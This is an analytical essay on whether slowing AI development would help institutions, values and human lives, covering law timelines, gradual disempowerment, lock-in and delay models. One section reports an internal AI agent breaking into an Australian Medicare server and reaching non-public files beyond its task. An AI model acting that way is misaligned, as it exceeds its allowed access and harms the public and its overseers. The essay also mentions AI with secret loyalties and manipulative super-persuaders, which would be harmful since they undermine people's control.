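In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI systems doing research to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different course "filled with far more risks".

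If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would turn out the same. But people and their institutions would not speed up nearly as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Can AI speed up the response too?

AI can also help people detect and respond to dangers, and AI Impacts counts this among the main objections to its argument. How much AI helps depends on which steps it can shorten.

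Suppose a new regulation takes 24 months. Officials spend 14 of them collecting evidence, analysing it and drafting the text, and the other ten go to public hearings, negotiations, votes and time for companies to comply. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the whole process takes 11.4 months, about half as long as before. But if technology also changes ten times as fast, it changes as much in those 11.4 months as it used to in 114, up from 24 months' worth of change under the old process. Even if the first part took no time, technology would change as much in the remaining ten months as it used to in 100.

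AI helps institutions most with tasks that need little debate, such as blocking an intruder or repairing a fault in a network, and least with settling conflicts between people's interests. Hearings and appeals are slow partly because they give people a chance to object, so a government that drops them to move faster also gives up some of the control it was trying to keep.

Another way to keep pace is to let AI make more of the decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this could increase people's effective control, because a well-aligned AI might carry out their wishes more competently than human officials do. This is plausible if people can still check the results and change their minds. But if they delegate because they can no longer follow events, they will also find it hard to tell whether the delegation is working.

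Governments may also be slow to adopt AI tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the US or UK could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

### How long laws take

The European Union's AI Act is "the first-ever legal framework on AI", according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In that time, METR's time horizon would grow about 50-fold if it doubled every seven months, or about 900-fold if it doubled every four. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models because the original proposal had none.

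Many of the EU AI Act's main requirements still do not apply. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the rules for standalone "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and policing, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. That is more than six and a half years after the law was proposed. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026.

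The postponement went much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures*, 2026). The member states gave their final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU can therefore change its AI law in about seven months when a deadline is close, at least if the change makes the law less demanding.

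California also moved faster than the EU did with its original law. SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026, a year after legislators introduced it. But it mainly requires disclosure, and the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A law that could stop a company from training a model would probably meet more resistance and take longer.

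### The breach that took three months to reach the prime minister

Governments also have to respond to incidents that have already happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament.

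OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then found a way to make another's Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password. The break-in happened between about four and five in the morning. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

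| What happened | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI found and recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the website | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| The news reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026). The government also added to the delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. But the government accounts for only about a tenth of the 92 days. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of recording it, the news would have arrived 26 days sooner. Earlier detection could have saved up to 54 days.

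Institutions can therefore become faster even if the speed of AI development doesn't change. OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and AI monitors could review such runs continuously.

The breach did little damage, so it matters mainly as a warning. AI Impacts quotes Carlsmith's point that the less time there is between the first serious warnings and highly capable agents, the less people can do with what they learn from those warnings. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, when agents will probably be far more capable than the one that broke in.

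### Why institutions serve people

Faster institutions may not protect people if those institutions stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers willing to obey. Once AI can do this work better or more cheaply, organisations that keep people involved in decisions fall behind those that don't. Each replacement may look sensible, but people gradually lose their influence over institutions.

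States depend on workers for tax revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports that across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes take about a third of what it costs to employ someone. If an AI agent does the job instead, that money becomes profit, which governments tax much less.

Consent matters in a similar way. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that professional soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to object to an illegal order.

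*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could lose control of their government. Officials start to treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and remove it step by step. People keep their votes and formal powers, but automated systems make the decisions that matter. The argument is theoretical, and its claim that the result would be permanent is much harder to support than its account of how the process might begin.

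States funded by oil offer a partial comparison, because they depend little on taxing their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly well but cannot vote out their rulers. A government that doesn't need its people's work may still keep them comfortable, but they have less leverage if it stops doing so.

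### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that all humans would be unlikely to lose power in this way if AI were well aligned. People would still own the machines, so the income from AI would go to people, and governments could tax it. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reasons to prevent it. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

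This objection is persuasive about the people at the top, but it offers little reassurance to anyone else. If a small group can still correct the AI systems, humanity hasn't lost control in the sense used here, but most people could suffer value loss.

Taxing the owners may also be harder than the essay suggests, because they may live abroad. Wossnig simulates an economy like Britain's that pays a foreign company for its AI. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or AI usage mostly miss the company's licence fees, and foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital. A levy on the company's domestic sales, or on the fees as they leave the country, works better. If AI companies take a growing share of output, ownership moves abroad faster and waiting to act costs more. Wossnig stresses that these results depend on the model's assumptions.

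Jedlička instead objects that writers on gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. Their scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, while people form movements, demand new laws and refuse to use technologies. This resistance could redirect AI development or stop it in some countries, and it could begin before AI is very capable because people react to what they expect. It could also go badly, so the objection is more a reason to doubt that humans would lose power smoothly than a reason to expect a good outcome.

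### Would slower change only postpone the result?

If competition always rewards replacing people, slower development might just delay the loss of human control by a few decades. The extra time helps only if people can build protections while they still have the power to demand them.

As an invented example, suppose that taxes on wages fall steadily from 80% of a government's revenue to 10%, and that citizens can force through a major reform only while the share is above 40%. They have four years to act if the decline takes seven years, and 12 if it takes 21. A reform that takes as long as the AI Act's high-risk rules would be finished in time only under the slower decline.

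The protection also has to last after people have lost their bargaining power. A later government could cancel a monthly payment to every citizen once it no longer needs their support. It might find it harder to take away shares that citizens already own, or to abolish courts and elections that have worked for generations. Norway was an established democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Norway is only one country, and its government still needs its people's work, but its history suggests that democracy is more likely to last if it is established before the wealth arrives.

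Some opportunities disappear early. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the US and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of getting everything, but only while neither knows who will win. AI researchers can influence their employers by threatening to leave, but they lose most of that influence once AI does their work. The employees who called for pacing in July 2026 would have had much less leverage if their companies hadn't needed them.

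*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can leave the problem for later, because a gradual process would give them time to understand it, and powerful AI could help them respond. But if AI replaced most workers within a few years, people would face much the same shortage of time to react as in a sudden crisis.

Slowing AI development now wouldn't always help institutions keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster progress in algorithms today could leave fewer improvements for AI to discover all at once later, which would make the fastest period of development less extreme. Institutions would have less time to prepare for that period but more time to respond during it.

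### Time that nobody uses

Institutions may do little with extra time if the danger isn't yet visible. Amodei says Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety faced this problem in 2023 and 2024. They expected dangerous capabilities within a few years, but most policymakers saw AI as closer to a new consumer app. Nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't predict a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

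Amodei says policymakers became more willing to act in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could seriously threaten computer security. He still thinks their first steps are at least a year behind the technology. His company would have to follow the resulting rules, so he isn't neutral, but the White House accord also came only after models had broken into outside systems.

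More time also does not guarantee better rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much. Raposo had hoped the EU would fix this in 2026, but considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave the EU more time. People who want stricter rules would make different changes, but a later deadline doesn't help them either if nobody improves the law in the meantime.

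A slowdown may help institutions most after a warning that everyone can see, if there is still time to act. Waiting for such a warning is risky, because companies can use their most capable models internally for months before outsiders learn what those models can do. Some preparations also take years regardless of warnings, because diplomats have to negotiate treaties and voters can usually replace their leaders only every few years.

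### Who would enforce a slowdown?

Any institution strong enough to slow AI development everywhere might itself become too powerful. Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI development, but he calls this his "most salient concern" about how they could do more harm than good.

The danger is much smaller when a company slows down by itself or a government regulates companies at home. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft without building any. An AI regulator could likewise approve or block new models without controlling them, while several companies continued to compete.

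Countries have no neutral authority that they all trust to limit how fast AI advances, partly because inspections can reveal secrets to a rival. Governments might avoid this problem by merging their work into a single international project, or one country might use overwhelming military power to impose limits on the others. In both cases, whoever sets the limits could also control the most capable AI.

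The longer a slowdown lasts, the more intrusive its enforcement must be. Carlsmith cites an estimate that, as methods have improved, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. After five years, inspectors would have to find computing clusters about 180 times smaller than at the start. Methods might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI did the research.

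Inspectors could instead try to stop people from discovering better methods, but they would have to watch researchers as well as data centres. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that this would work "extremely scary". He thinks that limits on computing power alone could probably hold for at least a few years, but may not be enough for a pause of several decades. A few years might be long enough to pass a law or two, but probably not to rebuild an economy in which most people no longer earn wages.

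Fast development can also concentrate power. Amodei warns that rapid progress could let a government or another group seize power by surprise, before courts and legislatures can respond. Carlsmith agrees that restraint could give countries time to protect their checks and balances, but considers the overall effect uncertain.

He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work, and using sunset clauses, which make their powers expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew them. But the powers would have to expire in stages to avoid releasing an overhang all at once, and somebody would need enough authority to manage the last stage.

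## Does speed affect which values survive?

A society could keep its institutions working throughout the arrival of advanced AI and end up serving values that its people would reject. The speed of development may not affect whether this happens. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013) that faster progress only brings humanity to the same destination sooner. If every invention of the nineteenth century had come a hundred years earlier, people in 1800 would have lived much better, but the year 3000 might look the same, because growth has physical limits and a head start eventually stops mattering.

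This argument depends on everything speeding up together, but AI would probably speed up technology much more than the debates, political campaigns and generational turnover that change values. AI could then make values permanent before people have finished revising them, or intensify competition before people have agreed on its limits. On the other hand, values may already be getting worse, in which case a slowdown would give them more time to deteriorate.

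### How AI could make values permanent

Lock-in happens when a set of values or institutions becomes practically impossible to change. The philosopher William MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, according to the magazine Prospect. Several moral outlooks are still competing, but the glass could harden and lock one of them in.

No regime has yet managed to preserve its values permanently. Dictators die and their heirs want different things, officials reinterpret founding texts, and rebels or foreign armies overthrow governments. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain how AGI could prevent most of these disruptions. AI officials would not age, so a regime would not need heirs. It could store a very detailed record of its values, perhaps even a simulated human mind, and consult that record whenever a new question came up. If an AI official's judgement began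 to shift, the regime could replace the official with an earlier copy.

Redundancy would protect the record from errors. If each copy of an AI judge has a 1% chance of misapplying the regime's values in a given case, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong in about 0.03% of cases, and a majority of nine in about one case in 80 million. But copies of the same mind would share its original flaws, so voting would preserve any mistakes the founders had made.

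Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could use AI to pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It would need AI systems aligned with its goals and enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. They argue only that this would be technically feasible. If they are right, better alignment lowers the risk of losing control but also makes it easier for an institution to lock in its goals deliberately.

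The date when AGI arrives determines which generation's values could be locked in. In 1800, slavery was legal in much of the world and no country gave women the same right to vote as men. A regime that became permanent then could have preserved slavery and unequal voting rights forever. People today may have equally serious moral blind spots.

A short takeoff makes it more likely that a single group will hold decisive power for a time, leaving fewer people with a say in which values survive. A developer with a six-month lead would be halfway through a one-year takeoff before its nearest rival began, but only a tenth of the way through a five-year one. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways a group with decisive power might use AI to seize a state, including better surveillance and AI systems with secret loyalties.

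In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want governments to be able to change their constitutions quickly during the transition, so that they can stay ahead of events. That is hard to combine with protection against lock-in, because someone planning a takeover would also want the power to rewrite the constitution in a week. A slower takeoff would reduce the need for such emergency powers.

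### Time for a long reflection

If lock-in is possible, there is a strong reason to first work out what is worth locking in. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity reduces the risk of catastrophe to a low level and then takes its time deciding what kind of future it wants. Until then, it would avoid irreversible choices such as how to divide and settle other star systems. Ord suggests spending centuries or more on this, and MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years.

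During a two-year slowdown in AI development, more people would learn what is at stake before anyone could make a permanent decision, and voters might get to replace a government. Two years is far too short to settle moral philosophy, but humanity could do most of its reflecting after building advanced AI, with AI's help, if whoever controls the first such systems leaves the large questions open. In that case, how many groups share power when AGI arrives matters more than how many years pass before it does.

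An AI that helps people reflect could also manipulate them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If someone changed their mind after talking to one, the cause might be reflection or manipulation. Bostrom and his coauthors suggest that consent might count in such a world only if the person also had a qualified AI adviser.

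Critics doubt that the extra time would help even without manipulation. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a society that held back growth for centuries would cut its moral thinking off from reality, because practical necessity has often driven progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are not safe enough to build or oversee powerful AI, or to serve as the model for its values, and that neither a pause nor a long reflection would correct that by itself. The economist Robin Hanson rejected the whole proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). A long reflection would also be hard to enforce, since one group that left early to settle space could make the decision for everyone. An authority able to stop every such group for centuries would itself be close to a lock-in.

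Waiting is also risky because good governments don't last forever. As an invented example, suppose the world's leading power has a tolerant government today. Each year, a tolerant government has a 1% chance of becoming intolerant, and an intolerant one has a 2% chance of becoming tolerant again. The table shows the chance that a tolerant government is in power when lock-in becomes possible.

| Years until lock-in is possible | Leading power is tolerant today | Leading power is intolerant today |
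|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 18% |
| 50 | 74% | 52% |
| 200 | 67% | 67% |

Delay moves both columns towards 67%, which is how often the leading power is tolerant in the long run. This gives people a reason to hurry if they think today's likely winners are unusually decent, and a reason to wait if they think those winners are unusually bad. Moral progress would strengthen the case for waiting by raising the long-run figure.

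The long-run figure could also fall. It would be 17% if AI surveillance cut an intolerant government's yearly chance of losing power from 2% to 0.2%. A long halt is therefore much less attractive if it leaves the world with AI good enough to keep dictators in power.

### How competition could wear values away

Values can also disappear without anyone seizing power. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls this value erosion. In the race models described earlier, companies give up safety to gain speed. Dafoe extends this to anything people care about that makes them less competitive, and gives privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible present-day examples. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dafoe later said that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition forces people through it. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the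 others have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways competition could eliminate things humans value once minds can run on computers and copy themselves. In one scenario, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better, until the economy is highly productive but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, beings who make time for friendship, art and play lose out to beings who only work.

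Small disadvantages are enough to produce this result if they last. Suppose people who spend some of their wealth on things they enjoy hold 99% of the world's wealth, and their share grows at 4% a year. Groups that reinvest everything hold the other 1%, which grows at 5%. The second group catches up after about 480 years. If AI raises both growth rates tenfold, to 40% and 50%, catching up takes about 67 years.

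As with gradual disempowerment, slower growth only postpones this outcome unless people use the time to agree on limits. Bostrom thought that preventing it would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could restrain competition everywhere, but it could also make its own values permanent, so protecting values from erosion may increase the risk of lock-in. If people gained several extra years, they could easily disagree about whether to use them to build a strong global authority or to prevent one.

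Some values survive competition. Many customers pay more for a safe car, so carmakers can profit from safety. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano expected altruistic values to gain influence over time. One reason might be that altruists can be patient. Someone who wants to help others in the distant future can work and invest as hard now as a selfish rival, and spend the money later. But this only helps values that people can act on later, and a parent can't postpone time with a child until the competition is over.

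Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, criticises Christiano's argument and explains why it matters. Preventing extinction is relatively more important if the future will probably be good, while preventing suffering on an enormous scale is relatively more important if not. Someone who doesn't expect a good future would want a slowdown only if it improved the values that survive, not just the odds that someone survives.

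Christiano was also less confident about machines than about altruists. His 2014 post *Three impacts of machine intelligence* warned that human values might no longer be the only ones shaping the future. Machines that make decisions could serve human interests or share human values, but they could also push society somewhere that people would find worthless. Altruists could then lose most of their influence even if they won every contest with selfish humans. Time spent on alignment would help, though an AI that faithfully serves its owner will also compete as ruthlessly as its owner asks.

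### Is human culture already drifting?

Hanson disputes the usual assumption among advocates of delaying AI development that human values will stay healthy in the meantime. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that human culture has been drifting into harmful patterns for more than a century, without anyone choosing them and with few people noticing.

Hanson's argument is based on natural selection. Cultures copy their habits imperfectly, and habits also change for reasons that have little to do with whether they work. This does little lasting damage when there are many separate cultures and the failing ones disappear. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and conditions changed slowly. War, famine and disease often destroyed a culture that had adopted bad habits, and its neighbours then replaced it.

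Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists for changing norms quickly. The peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, in Hanson's view, into a single elite culture that spans the world. Cultures now rarely die. Selection still works well for things one company or person can change alone, such as a product or a business method, but badly for norms that everybody around them shares, such as when to marry and how many children to have.

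Falling birth rates are Hanson's main example. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution*, he explains that in standard growth theory, innovation stops once population declines. He therefore expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink over the coming centuries, while small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, take over. A group of 400,000 people that kept doubling every 20 years would number about 400 million after 200 years and 13 billion after 300.

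If Hanson is right, a long delay has a downside that the safety calculations leave out. The people who eventually build advanced AI might have worse values or weaker institutions than people today, or there might be too few researchers left to build it. But changes this large take decades or centuries, so this is a serious objection to a long reflection but a weak one to a slowdown of a year or two.

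The evidence for harmful drift is also uneven. Birth rates have clearly fallen, but some of Hanson's other examples, such as overregulation and too much spending on education, are harmful only if one accepts his views about them. A "maladaptive" culture is one that will leave fewer descendants, which isn't the same as being bad. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether people would be better off today if culture had frozen in 1500. Most people living then would have been horrified by some of the changes that people now value most, such as women voting.

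Faster AI development wouldn't necessarily stop the drift either. Hanson thinks human-level AI could restore selection pressure, but only if AI systems were free to evolve cultures independent of human ones. Most people who worry about losing control would regard that as the catastrophe they want to prevent. AI could also make the drift worse. In an interview that Wiblin summarises, the computer scientist David Duvenaud warns that machines might increasingly produce culture for other machines, and that this culture could evolve in ways that harm humans.

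### Whose values count?

Someone in 1500 who wanted to preserve the values of the time would have wanted them locked in early. People today are glad that didn't happen, but they face the same choice about their own descendants. Every decade of delay is a risk if the goal is for the future to reflect present values, at least for those whose values would win now. But if the future should reflect what people would value after careful thought, an early lock-in is one of the worst possible outcomes, and some of what Hanson calls drift may be progress.

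The second view depends on the assumption that people who reflected for long enough would mostly agree, which would make it worth waiting for them to do so. *Better Futures*, a series from the research group Forethought, argues against expecting most people to converge on the right values, and considers whether those who still disagree could trade with one another. A person who cares about wild animals might give up a claim to distant galaxies in return for the animals' protection. Such trades could happen without anyone changing their values, but only if many groups have something to trade. If people will have to rely on trade rather than agreement, it is more important for a slowdown to keep power widely shared than to leave time for philosophy.

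Some values would probably survive even if power were concentrated, because they would cost so little to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. A ruler who cared even slightly about other people might do this, so for such values the most important thing is to avoid a ruler who doesn't care at all. Faster growth would bring that abundance sooner. But money can't settle a conflict between people who want a religious state and people who want a secular one, or between those who want AI systems to have rights and those who don't. Lock-in has the highest stakes in these conflicts, because whoever loses may lose permanently.

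Digital minds would make it harder to say who should take part in these decisions. Suppose a country concludes that a million of them are persons and gives them the vote. If their number doubles every month, they will outnumber 100 million human voters after seven months. Bostrom and colleagues think a democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. One possible compromise is to make voting rights hereditary, so a mind that copies itself must share its vote with the copy. A legislature could debate such a rule for years if it started before anyone could make the copies. If it started afterwards, it would have only a few months, and some of the voters electing it might already be copies.

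## What does waiting cost?

People will keep dying of ordinary causes during any extra years spent on safety research, lawmaking or reflection. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. It might also help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. If so, a delay would mean that some people die who could have been saved, and that the world is exposed to these other dangers for longer.

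### When is another year worth it?

Carlsmith sets out a rule for deciding when to stop waiting. Another year of delay is worthwhile as long as

Yearly fall in AI risk > yearly background risk that safe advanced AI would remove

The size of the background risk depends on whether we consider only people alive today or humanity's whole future. For people alive today, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe, so deaths from any cause count. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which makes the background risk about 0.75% a year. For humanity's whole future, those deaths are still terrible, but later generations get to live. Only another existential catastrophe would do as much damage to that future as an AI catastrophe, and Carlsmith puts the chance of one from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year.

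Suppose advanced AI would carry a 20% risk if developers launched it now, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so the risk falls by 2 percentage points in the first year and 1.8 in the second. If we count only people alive today, it is worth waiting 10 years, until the risk is about 7%. If we count the whole future, it is worth waiting 29 years, until the risk is just under 1%.

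Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and thinks research could easily exceed both thresholds for several years, though perhaps not for decades. So he favours a delay of at least a few years if the world could coordinate it well. But he criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less, or who want something like a formal proof of safety before restarting. If the risk is only 1%, a decade of research that removed all of it would lower it by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year, which only matches the background risk.

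The rule leaves out the danger from AI systems already in use, which is the cost of waiting in Gan's formula for a short pause. The total cost of waiting should include both this danger and the cost already in the rule, and the danger could be the larger of the two.

If the risk from AI is small enough, delaying AI can increase the total risk. An early calculation by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100 gives about 0.16 points a year. If 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk, each year of delay removes only 0.125 points, so getting AI sooner is slightly safer. If the AI risk were 20%, the same research would remove 0.5 points a year, and delay would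 be safer. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's numbers and noted that the other risks may not be spread evenly. For example, if a dangerous technology will not arrive until 2060, bringing AI forward from 2050 to 2045 does not reduce exposure to it.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to deploy AGI at a risk of a few percent. Selfish people should accept more risk, because AGI might also save them from dying. Better safety techniques might then backfire, because a government that would never launch a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone might launch it if those techniques cut the chance to 50%.

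### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which several writers have used. The patient might die on the operating table, but will die fairly soon without surgery. Waiting for a better surgeon could help, though the disease might kill the patient first.

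Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. If it goes well, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

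(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. The cut-off depends heavily on how many years of life success would add. If it adds only 20, so that people can expect 60 years instead of 40, the cut-off is 33%.

"Now or never" is rarely the real choice, so Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk while people wait. The delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is

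Best delay in years = (1 / r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research lowers it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. The table shows some results.

| Risk of launching today | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
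|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and research is fairly slow. Very fast research soon achieves most of what it can. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme.

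Launching after the best delay can still be very dangerous. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 8.8 years, and the launch then has a 32% chance of killing everyone. Another year of research would lower that chance by about 1.6 percentage points, but during that year about 1.6% of the population would die when they would otherwise have survived the launch.

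The 2.5% death rate makes the first years of waiting look more harmful than they would be. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average remaining life of 40 years, but most people alive today are young, and only about 0.75% of the world's population will die in the next year. If the starting risk is 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, using 0.75% instead lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

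### Impatience, better lives and the worst off

One of Bostrom's later models discounts the future by 3% a year, so a year of life counts for less the later it comes. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97% to about 44%. In the eight-month case, the best delay grows to 2.6 years.

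But superintelligence might also make life better. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, launching immediately would again be best in the same case, even with the discount. Bostrom also considers a version in which each extra year matters less to people who already expect many. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and taking this reluctance into account favours somewhat longer delays.

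The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch, and someone living in misery has less to lose. Bostrom argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore bring the launch forward. An opposing view is that people who have reached about 70 have already had a full life, so the young have the most to lose from a reckless launch. Bostrom answers that old age is unattractive mainly because of illness and loss, which he expects superintelligence to cure. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

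Older people may not agree that they should want a faster launch. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes accelerating AI as "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65. Bostrom acknowledges that people may state preferences that differ from what his models imply, because they disagree about the risk or care about their grandchildren. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since young people also want their parents and grandparents to live.

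### Who is missing from the calculation?

Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves those of future generations for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper on delayed technology found that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely. Carlsmith says that ignoring future people in this context would be "a morally glaring omission".

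Bostrom has replied that he does not think this view is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complex view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

That is a fair defence of the exercise, but present people also care about what happens after they die, and even a modest concern for the future can more than double the delay they would accept. In the case with the 32% risk at launch, the best delay for themselves is 8.8 years, which gives them a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that to protect future generations, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 16%.

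Another objection starts from footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. In the simple model, a treatment that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. Most people would find the treatment monstrous. But for anyone who cares about the future, the gamble is worse, because the treatment at least leaves survivors who can have children and rebuild.

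Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He is right about the model. He also notes that the treatment would leave people with extremely unequal lives, and he sees a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress. This distinction is less convincing for a developer that launches the system itself, since its decision could kill everyone.

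The benefit of superintelligence is also uncertain. The figure of 1,400 years depends on superintelligence almost abolishing disease and ageing, and on everyone getting the treatments. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because accidents and infections might become rarer too. But people would lose less by waiting if medicine could also extend lives greatly without superintelligence.

### How much risk is growth worth?

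Economists have asked a similar question about income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it, but also has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. People should keep using the AI as long as

Growth rate / yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life / yearly consumption

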